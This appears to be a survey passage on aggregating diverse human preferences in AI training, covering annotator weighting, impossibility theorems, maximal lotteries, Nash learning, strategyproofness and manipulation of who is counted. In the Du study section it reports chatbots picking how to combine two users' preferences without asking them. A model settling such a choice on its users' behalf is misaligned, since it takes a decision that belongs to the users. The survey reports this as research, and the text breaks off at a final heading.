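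They applied the framework to preferences about kidney allocation, food donations (with data from *WeBuildAI*), trolley problems and chatbot responses. On the chatbot data, with 2,387 annotators, the weighted sum, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a random model would have. Floors removed the harm beyond the chosen limit but lowered the average gain, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people. On kidneys and food, participants mostly agreed about which considerations counted in an option's favour but differed on how much they counted, so the loss from following a random person was much smaller than it could be in theory.

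These calculations rely on each person's preferences being a weighted sum of known features, and the chatbot study reduced every response to 15 of them. If those features omit something a group cares about, a floor doesn't protect the group from losing it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them.

### Who may set the weights?

The answer depends on why annotators' judgments matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with it.

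| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | As part of what the developer wants to measure |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a dispute that needs a fair rule |

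OpenAI's InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. When they recruited annotators, agreeing with the designers less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate. Given that aim, it isn't a flaw that the annotators don't represent the public, though one can still object to the aim itself.

When developers use groups' preferences as evidence about facts, the weights should depend on how reliable each group is, and including people with varied experiences matters more than matching each group's share of the population. People in a small minority may be the only ones who notice that a response would harm them, and a proportional sample could easily include none of them. When developers use the preferences as evidence about a community's views, proportions matter because the sample serves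 as a poll.

Under the authority model, annotators form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and their only claim to decide is that they were randomly selected as representatives. Sortition fits this model well, but the hard panel's 89 members from outside the United States do not. Their answers may be good evidence of what Americans think if people with similar characteristics think alike, but they have no standing to decide on Americans' behalf. Authority also requires the developer to accept the panel's decisions. A company that overrules a panel whenever it disagrees is only extending its own judgment, and Coyne warns that calling the process democratic then lets the company shift responsibility while keeping all of its control.

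Coyne recommends using different annotators for different questions. A company can decide its chatbot's tone, experts can judge medical accuracy, a sample of the community can say what is offensive, and a representative panel can decide how the chatbot should handle political controversy. This is more sensible than using one set of weights for every question, but the separate judgments still have to be combined when, for example, the most accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne accepts this and suggests asking whether the designers, the evidence or a representative body should settle the conflict.

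Before developers can set weights, they must decide who belongs to the population. Seth Baum (2020) argues that there is no single view of society for an AI system to follow, because designers must first make three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Sana and colleagues gave standing to American adults, which is reasonable for an experiment but leaves out children and everyone abroad whom an American chatbot might affect. Leaving people out gives them a weight of zero, and reweighting the remaining annotators can't correct this. A vote on who should have standing doesn't settle the matter either, because someone must first decide who can vote in it.

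### Language models that choose the rule themselves

Chatbots can also end up choosing between rules if two users ask for a joint recommendation without saying how to combine their preferences. Du (2026) tested this in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* with pairs of users who had rated five options. In one case, the ratings were as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
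| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the ratings gives both users the same weight and selects option C, which has the highest total, 10 points, even though the first user gives it only 1. The second rule, max-min for two people, selects the option whose lowest rating is highest. That is option D, which has a minimum of 4 and a total of 8.

Du generated 1,000 sets of ratings at random and took another 1,000 from real film ratings. The two rules chose different options in 1,200 of these 2,000 cases. Du gave all 2,000 cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in three versions, collecting 18,000 responses. In one version, the users didn't mention who should decide how to combine their preferences. In another, they kept that decision for themselves, and in the third, they left it to the model.

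| When the two rules disagreed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option, authority not mentioned | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option, users kept the decision | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended one option, users left it to the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the highest total, left to the model, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
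| Chose the highest total, left to the model, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When an instruction left the decision to the users, the models almost always explained which option each approach would lead to and asked the users to choose. They still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases when it was both users' favourite, so they weren't generally reluctant to answer. Without the instruction, they nearly always settled the question themselves.

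Which users benefited then depended on the chatbot. In the case above, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen chose C when the decision was up to them, and Claude chose D. When Du told the models which rule to use, they made no mistakes in 1,500 trials, so they could apply both. No model had a stable rule of its own, since repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

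The test used numerical ratings, two users and a single exchange, whereas people usually describe their preferences in words and can object to a recommendation. Du also assumes that one person's 4 is equal to another's. Both rules require this assumption, but the ratings can't establish it. One sentence from the users was enough to make the models ask how to combine their preferences, so a simple remedy in this setting would be for developers to make asking the default whenever reasonable rules give different results.

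## Do majority cycles and Arrow's theorem limit AI alignment?

A developer who trains one model for millions of people has to choose in advance how to combine their preferences. Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that no democratic rule can make such a model respect everyone's values. Mishra treats annotators as voters and responses as options, then applies impossibility theorems by Arrow and Sen.

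### Mishra's argument

Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for ranking three or more responses that satisfies transitivity, unanimity and independence makes one annotator a dictator. Mishra concludes that no voting rule is uniquely right for democratic training, so two companies could hire annotators with the same preferences and still produce different models. Mishra therefore wants developers to publish the rule they use.

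Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can accept every possible profile, respect unanimity, and also let at least two people each decide between a pair of options that concerns only that person, such as two colours for their own walls.

In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he reads the book himself, "nobody" beats "the prude", and "the libertine" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the libertine", so the three results form a cycle and every option loses to another.

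Mishra concludes that any AI system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and that developers should build models for narrower groups. But the paper's example doesn't produce a conflict. One annotator puts three statements about a political party in the order 3, 1, 2, and the other puts them in the order 2, 3, 1. The second annotator's preference decides both private comparisons, so statement 2 satisfies every condition.

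The inference is also too strong. Both theorems show only that every rule fails for some set of preferences, which may not be the preferences people actually have. In Sen's example, the conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If users cared only about their own conversations, a chatbot that adapted to each of them could respect everyone's private preferences. The conflict returns if users object to what the chatbot tells other people.

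Arrow's theorem doesn't make RLHF impossible either. RLHF ranks responses by the Borda rule, which avoids dictatorship by violating independence. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe weakening independence as the general way to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoers when the only input is rankings. They see the theorems as a reason to use social choice theory, because researchers in that field have studied the drawbacks of each way around them for decades.

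Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and by which rule to combine it. In one design, a jury of annotators ranks the responses, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns only from the result. In another, the developer trains a model that predicts how different kinds of people would rate a response. When a user asks a question, the system generates many answers and a simulated population votes on them. They leave open whether all annotators should count equally, since some have more experience and others may copy their neighbours' opinions.

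### Choosing one response instead of ranking them all

Arrow's theorem is about rules that rank all the options, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that only choose a winner, or even a set of acceptable options. A chatbot therefore doesn't avoid this kind of limit by giving one answer instead of a ranking.

For example, among the groups with 40, 35 and 25 votes, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the model answers x, its choice between x and z depends on y, because without y, z would beat x by 60 votes to 40. A rule called ranked pairs breaks such a cycle by dropping the majority with the smallest margin. In this case it drops z's win over x, which leaves the ranking x, y, z. This is a reasonable way to choose, but groups with 60 of the 100 votes still prefer z to x.

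A reward model gives every response a number, so it necessarily ranks them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that rewards can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Without a cycle or a tie, one can order the responses so that each beats all those below it, then give them decreasing rewards. A cycle makes such an order impossible. Even when there is no cycle, RLHF may not find rewards that agree with the majorities, because it ranks responses by their Borda scores.

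### How likely cycles are among a model's responses

Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, the probability of a cycle is 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so on average 6.7 of them form a cycle. With 20 responses, the average is 63.

Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as responses are added. Their model of preferences includes impartial culture but also allows some rankings to be more likely than others.

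They also calculate how quickly the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks as the number of responses, n, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to 1/√n for three annotators, and almost in proportion to 1/n for a large odd number of annotators. A hundred times as many responses therefore make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely with three annotators, and nearly a hundred times less likely with many.

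These results are proved for an assumed model and don't measure how often annotators' choices form cycles. The result about winners requires the model's weights to stay within fixed bounds as responses are added. Real responses differ more than those bounds allow, since nearly everyone prefers a fluent answer to gibberish. Cycles are also rare in large elections.

A cycle also matters only if it affects what the model produces. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) refers to the Smith set, the smallest set of responses that each beat every response outside it by majority vote. If someone asks for a summary of the French Revolution, there may be no summary that beats all the others, but each of a few good ones may beat all the rest. A cycle among bad summaries is then harmless, and a cycle among the good ones may not matter much. A cycle matters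 more if the responses in it take different sides on a political question.

### Maximal lotteries

If every response loses to another, the model can choose at random using a maximal lottery. This lottery gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other response or lottery beats it by expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984.

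In the example, x beats y by 30 votes, y beats z by 50 and z beats x by 20. Suppose the model produces x, y and z with probabilities p, q and r. Its expected margins are:

- against x: 20r − 30q
- against y: 30p − 50r
- against z: 50q − 20p

None of these may be negative, so all three must be zero. The probabilities are then 50% for x, 20% for y and 30% for z. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

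The lottery changes with the weights:

| Votes of A, B and C | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 45, 35, 20 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 45, 30, 25 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 49, 26, 25 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 51, 24, 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In a maximal lottery, more votes don't always help a group. As long as each group has less than half the votes, x's probability is 100% minus twice C's share, y's is 100% minus twice A's, and z's is 100% minus twice B's. If A takes five votes from C, A's favourite, x, becomes more likely. But if A takes them from B, A is worse off, because its last choice, z, gains ten percentage points from its second choice, y.

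In the last row, x is a Condorcet winner and the lottery is certain to select it. Moving two votes from B to A raises x's probability from 50% to 100%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues base much of their case for maximal lotteries on a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt (2020). Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only one rule satisfies unanimity, independence and anonymity, and that rule ranks the maximal lottery highest. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because Brandl and Brandt's doesn't require the collective preference to be transitive. The cycle among x, y and z remains, but some lottery is always unbeaten. With unequal weights, the rule still satisfies unanimity and independence, but not anonymity.

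Independence here means that the collective preference between x and z doesn't depend on y. Adding y can still change the probability of choosing x. Without y, the lottery always selects z, but with y it selects x half the time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and others at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Because the preference model scores pairs, it can represent a cycle.

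Training is then a game between two language models, each trained to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing its behaviour alone. A model at the equilibrium wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. For a single prompt and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium is by definition a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds when some people are indifferent, provided those people choose at random.

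They used a version called Self-Play Preference Optimization. The model writes several responses, and each one's reward is its average probability of beating the others. RLHF also rewards a high win rate, but against the fixed responses in the dataset, while here the opponents change as the model does. In the example, a model that starts with equal probabilities first moves towards y, which has the highest average win rate. Once y is common, x does better because it beats y, and then z does better because it beats x. The method averages the successive versions of the model to approximate the equilibrium.

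Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by having Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, name its favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons.

| Simulated population | RLHF | Maximal lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| 40% red, green, blue; 60% blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
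| Three equal groups in a cycle | Green every time | About 33% each |

In the first population, red has 7 Borda points per five people and blue has 6, although 60% rank blue first. Removing green changes RLHF's choice from red to blue. In the cycle, no colour has an advantage, so RLHF chose green by chance in training.

The experiment confirms the theory but doesn't test the hardest parts of applying it. The answers were single words, and the maximal lottery method used the exact percentages in the dataset instead of a learned preference model. A tenth of each training batch was an even mix of the three colours, to help the method explore. The test of independence used a population with a Condorcet winner, which is the easy case.

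In earlier studies that Maura-Rivero and colleagues review, Nash learning did better than RLHF at summarising real texts, and its preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did. However, another language model, PaLM 2, judged the final summaries, so the result provides little evidence about groups of people who disagree.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Another way to avoid Arrow's conclusion is to use the strength of people's preferences. Pairwise choices contain some information about strength, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers x to y with probability

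1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u(x) and u(y) are the utilities and η measures how consistently annotators choose the response they value more. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but with separate utilities for each person.

Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose η is 5. A fifth of the annotators value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses response a in 99% of its comparisons and the majority in 38%, so every response, including a, wins about half the time. Yet the average utility of response a is 0.2, and that of each other response is 0.08.

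*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve and the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

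They prove that if each annotator makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. If drift is unconstrained, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit and, for large η, at least about η, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
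|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent annotators make the problem worse. If people always chose the response they valued more, however small the difference, their choices would contain no information about how strongly they preferred it, and Borda's distortion would be infinite.

The proof for Nash learning uses its defining property, that the trained model wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted model. One of these is the model with the highest average utility, and a model with a much lower average could not win half its comparisons against it.

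RLHF can do far worse when the developer limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. Suppose η is 5 and there are three responses. For 97% of annotators, a is worth 0.2, b is worth 0 and c is worth 1. For the other 3%, b is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Response c appears in the dataset 200 times as often as a or b, so the rewards of a and b depend mostly on how often they beat c. Response b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats it 3.2% of the time, so b gets the higher reward.

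If the starting model almost never produces c, the limit on drift leaves a choice between a and b. RLHF then chooses b, although a's average utility is more than six times b's. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 71% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's loss in such cases can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning's guarantee stays the same.

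The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. Their bounds also describe the worst case, so they don't establish that Nash learning does better on typical data.

Asking annotators for more information would help too. Halpern and colleagues review studies in which two comparisons per annotator are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of people and how common each type is. Asking for the best of three responses can also work, and the time people take to decide may indicate how strongly they feel.

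### Objections to Nash learning

Random answers don't suit some questions. For example, two patients who ask about the same medicine should not get different doses because annotators disagreed. Defenders of random choice can reply that chatbots already choose their words at random, and that a maximal lottery mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair to the other side. They also suggest voting rules that select several responses, which the chatbot could combine into one list so that each user would see the disagreement.

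A majority can also override a minority completely. If 51% of annotators rank the same response first, the lottery produces it every time, and the other 49% never get their favourite. Liu and colleagues welcome the mixing in Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it occurs only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, the probabilities don't match the groups' sizes, so a developer who wants proportional influence needs a different rule. In the original example, B has 35% of the votes and gets its favourite 20% of the time, while C has 25% and gets its favourite 30% of the time.

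Near-duplicates cause less trouble than under Borda, but they can still change the outcome. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the total probability of the response and its copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a slightly different version can, however small the difference. Suppose two answers tie at 50% each, and the developer adds a reworded version of the first that 50.1% of people prefer to each of the originals. The new version is a Condorcet winner, so its probability is 100%.

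Nash learning probably also takes more compute to train. A reward model scores eight responses in eight steps, but a preference model needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair. The opponent also changes throughout training, so the model has to keep adapting. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained for 30 passes with the maximal lottery method and four with RLHF, but they used different batch sizes and did not compare compute, so these figures don't measure the difference.

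### Keeping several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and keep the disagreement between them. One reward model can't represent the cycle among x, y and z, but three can. Suppose one ranks the responses x, y, z and has a weight of 40%, another ranks them y, z, x with 35%, and the third ranks them z, x, y with 25%. They reproduce the majorities of 65% for x over y, 75% for y over z and 60% for z over x.

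Max-min training uses one reward model for each group. As an alternative, Halpern and others proposed in 2025 to look for a small ensemble of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' choices. This method, which Halpern and colleagues summarise in their survey, doesn't require sorting annotators into groups first.

However, the ensemble may not correspond to real groups, because populations with different favourites can produce the same comparisons, as in the 50–50 splits described earlier.

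The developer also has to decide how to use the ensemble. The chatbot can present several answers, write a statement that most people could accept, or follow the reward model closest to the user's own views. Matching each user avoids many conflicts, but it can reinforce what people already believe. Choosing a reward model at random according to the weights is a random dictatorship, so it gives each group influence in proportion to its weight.

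These uses still require a common rule when one person's answer affects others. If annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and each group gets its own model, anyone could get the instructions by choosing the most permissive model. Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar concern that separate AI systems for separate groups may conflict because their goals differ.

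## Can groups gain by misreporting their preferences or manipulating who is counted?

Every rule so far has used the groups' reported preferences as given, so a group that knows the rule may get a better result by misreporting its own. In the original example, A (40 votes) ranks x, y, z, B (35) ranks y, z, x, and C (25) ranks z, x, y. Under Borda, y wins, which is C's last choice. If C moves x to the top of its ballot, x wins instead, which C prefers to y.

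| Ballots | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 105 | **110** | 85 |
| C reports x, z, y | **130** | 110 | 60 |
| A reports x, z, y with all 40 votes | 105 | 70 | **125** |
| A reports x, z, y with 10 of its 40 votes | **105** | 100 | 95 |

A can also try to help x by ranking y, x's main rival, last. If A does this with all 40 votes, the move backfires, because the points that y loses go to z, A's last choice. If A's members vote separately and 6 to 19 of them rank y last, x wins. A therefore has to know roughly how the others will vote and control how many of its own members misreport.

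### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from the voters' rankings, and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if the same voter's favourite always wins. Like Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't assume anonymity, so it also applies when votes have unequal weights. If groups vote as blocs, each bloc counts as one voter in the theorem.

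The case of two groups shows why. Once group 1 has submitted its ranking, the results that group 2 can still bring about form a menu. Under a strategyproof rule, group 2 always gets its favourite from the menu, since otherwise it could gain by misreporting. Suppose group 1 ranks x, z, y, and the menu contains x and y but not z. If group 2 ranks z, y, x, the result is y. But if group 1 had put z first, both groups would have ranked z first and z would have won, which group 1 prefers to y. Group 1 therefore has a reason to misreport. It never has one only if the menu is either group 1's favourite alone, so that group 1 decides, or the full list of options, so that group 2 decides. A further step shows that the same group decides every time.

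The theorem has some exceptions. Weighted majority is strategyproof when there are only two options, and so is the weighted median when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose A, B and C want to spend 20, 40 and 80 million on a programme. The weighted average is 42 million, and A can lower it to 34 million by claiming to want no spending. The weighted median is B's 40 million. A already wants less than that, so asking for even less changes nothing, and asking for more than 40 million could only move the result further from what A wants. This works because the median does not depend on how far A and C are from it, so the result would still be 40 million if C wanted 800 million.

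### Averaging moral preferences

In the Moral Machine, an online project, millions of people judged which lives a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and others proposed summarising each participant's answers as a preference vector, a list of numbers for how much the person values each feature of an outcome. The car would follow the average of all the vectors. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed how this averaging affects a minority.

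The model has two groups, and the minority makes up a share α of the population, where α is less than half. Members of each group share the same preference vector, which has length 1. In each random dilemma, the difference between the two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction, so two groups whose vectors are θ degrees apart disagree in a fraction θ/180 of dilemmas.

The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. If it is φ degrees from the majority's, the minority wins φ/θ of the disputes, where

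tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

If both groups report truthfully, the results are as follows.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a minority of 30% | Disputes won by a minority of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share, and it loses the most when the groups disagree most. It still does better under averaging than under a majority vote on each dilemma, which it would lose every time.

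Strategic reporting removes this advantage. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal to its own true vector. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each group reports one particular vector and neither can gain by changing it, so the majority must have exactly what it wants and wins every dispute. For example, suppose a minority of 30% is 120° from the majority. In equilibrium, the minority reports a vector 90° from the majority's true vector, which pulls the average as far as possible in the minority's direction. The majority cancels this pull by reporting a vector about 25° to the other side of its true vector.

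Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). This limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 138° for one of 40%. If the groups are further apart, at least one of them can always gain by changing its report.

These are mathematical results and don't show real participants behaving strategically. Feffer and colleagues assume identical preferences within each group for simplicity. They say the problems remain when members differ, but don't prove it. They also let people report vectors directly, whereas Moral Machine participants only chose between pairs of outcomes. They argue informally that group members needn't collude if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. But one person among millions hardly moves the average and has little reason to work out how best to misreport.

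Feffer and colleagues point out that taking the median of each number in the vectors is strategyproof in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is truthful, because more than half of the numbers are its own. A random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides, is both strategyproof and proportional. The usual objection is that it leaves too much to chance, and that one person chosen this way shouldn't settle a momentous question for everyone.

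### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

RLHF ranks responses by the Borda rule, so annotators can have a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues noted. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences have the same weakness. In one example, response a scores 0.5 on each of two features, and response b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Annotator 1 values only the first feature and annotator 2 only the second. The total value is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a method that maximises the total chooses a.

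Annotator 1 can change this by pretending to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. The reported total for *a* drops to 0.5, so the method chooses *b*. Annotator 1 now gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and annotator 2 gets nothing. A similar lie works against max-min training, because someone who exaggerates how bad a response would be for them looks like the person who needs protection.

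Preventing all such lies can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose each of k annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth almost 1 to each of them. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total welfare of nearly k, while following any one annotator gives about 1. A version of Gibbard's theorem for random rules shows that a strategyproof method can only follow individual annotators, choose between two responses fixed in advance, or pick at random among such rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the possible welfare, which is 1% with 100 annotators.

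They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates. The most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The proof assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for features such as detail and brevity.

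The method's welfare guarantee also relies on the median approaching the average as more annotators take part, which may not happen if opinions are lopsided. If 70% of annotators value a feature at −1 and 30% value it at 3, the average is 0.2, so more of the feature would raise total welfare. But the median is −1, so the method would give people as little of the feature as possible, however many annotators took part. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs but don't test it on a language model.

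Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic about systems that make many separate decisions. If annotators vote on each decision separately, and more support for an option never makes it less likely to be chosen, each annotator does best by voting honestly. Exaggeration doesn't help, because a vote records only which side a person is on. This result depends on their assumption that a person's welfare adds up over the decisions.

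Under the same assumptions, pooled RLHF is strategyproof only if annotators choose without randomness. An annotator who slightly prefers a response might normally choose it 60% of the time, and can gain influence by choosing it every time. Further training that pushes the model towards the response with the highest reward can also bring back the Borda rule's incentives to misreport.

The loss can again be large, because these votes ignore how strongly people feel. If most people have a weak preference and a few have a strong opposite one, random dictatorship usually follows the majority and badly harms the few. The loss was limited in all four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, but they calculated it from estimated preferences and didn't retrain a chatbot.

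### Rewarding accuracy

If a question has an answer that someone can check later, the weights themselves can reward honesty. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who report, for example, how likely it is that a road is congested. Each worker starts with the same weight. After every round, the platform checks the answer and multiplies each weight by

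1 − α × (report − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α, which is now a step size, controls how quickly the weights change. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 60%, 0.28 if they report 80% and 0.40 if they report 100%, so honesty preserves the most weight.

A poorly chosen formula can reward misreporting. In an example from Hao and Duan, a report gets a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same worker would then have an expected weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 80%. If a scheme instead estimates accuracy from agreement with other workers, workers can gain weight by copying the majority.

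Hao and Duan prove that over T rounds with N workers, their method's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T × ln N / 2). The median has no such guarantee, because it doesn't take into account which workers have been most accurate. With 50 workers, the limit averages 0.04 per round over 10,000 rounds but 0.42 over 100, while always answering 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25. If updates are weekly, 100 rounds take about two years, so the guarantee by itself is of little use over that period. Unlike Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan tested their method by fine-tuning a language model, and they report significant gains on real-world datasets.

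The method assumes that workers want weight or payment. A resident who wants less traffic on their street might falsely report congestion there and accept the loss of weight. The method also can't settle moral or political questions, because there is no outcome to check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage honest answers to subjective questions. But these schemes also work only if people care more about the payment than the result.

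### Splitting, merging and flooding

A group can also gain influence without misreporting its preferences, by changing how many groups or voters there appear to be. Suppose three groups have two votes each, and one of them splits into two groups with one vote each. If a proposal needs all six votes, each original group has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. After the split, each of the four groups has 1/4, so the two halves together have 1/2. If a proposal needs only five votes, the three original groups are still all necessary and have 1/3 each. But after the split, a proposal needs both of the other groups and only one of the two halves, so the halves' combined index drops to 1/6. If there were ten groups with two votes each, splitting one would raise its combined index from 10% to 18% if all 20 votes were necessary, but lower it to 1.8% if 19 were enough.

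Merging reverses these effects, so whether groups gain by splitting or merging depends on the quota. The calculation assumes that the two halves act independently. If they always vote together, their combined power stays the same.

Splitting is more dangerous if it changes the total weight. Under square-root weights, groups with 1, 4, 9 and 16 million members have 1, 2, 3 and 4 votes. If the largest divides into four groups of 4 million, each gets 2 votes. Together they have 8 of 14 votes, enough to decide everything if they vote alike. Weights proportional to population remove this incentive, because the parts have the same total weight as the whole.

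In AI training, a group can gain by adding people. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, group 1 needs more than two thirds of the comparisons for its favourite to win. If it has 60 of 100 equally active annotators, recruiting 21 more is enough.

Open feedback channels are easier to flood. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 10,000 rate one response each. If 1,000 organised users each submit 20 ratings, they supply two thirds of the ratings, although they are only 0.1% of users. Giving each person the same total weight would reduce their share to 9%, but only if the developer can detect fake accounts. Choosing the raters by lottery is a stronger defence, because people can't join just to influence the result.

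### Manipulating who counts

Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that research on strategic voting is too narrow, because people can also manipulate who has standing, how a system measures their values, and how it combines them. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or draw group boundaries to favour one side, as in gerrymandering. Outsiders can hack the system or pressure its designers. A designer can also pick whichever defensible rule produces the result they want, which is hard to detect because the rule looks reasonable.

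Even after the rules are fixed, people can change who is counted by changing the population. Baum's most extreme example is a country that kills its rivals so that an AI system designed to follow everyone alive follows only the survivors. Similarly, the values of Indigenous peoples would carry more weight in any count of living people if those peoples had not suffered genocide, and a system that ignores this rewards the violence. If AI systems ever had standing, someone could dominate the vote by copying software.

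Baum doesn't consider all influence bad, since education and moral argument also change people's values. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They can't get it from the aggregated values, because those values depend on which influence the designers have already allowed. His paper surveys possibilities without estimating how likely they are, and he notes that few AI systems of this kind exist outside research.

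### How realistic are strategic annotators?

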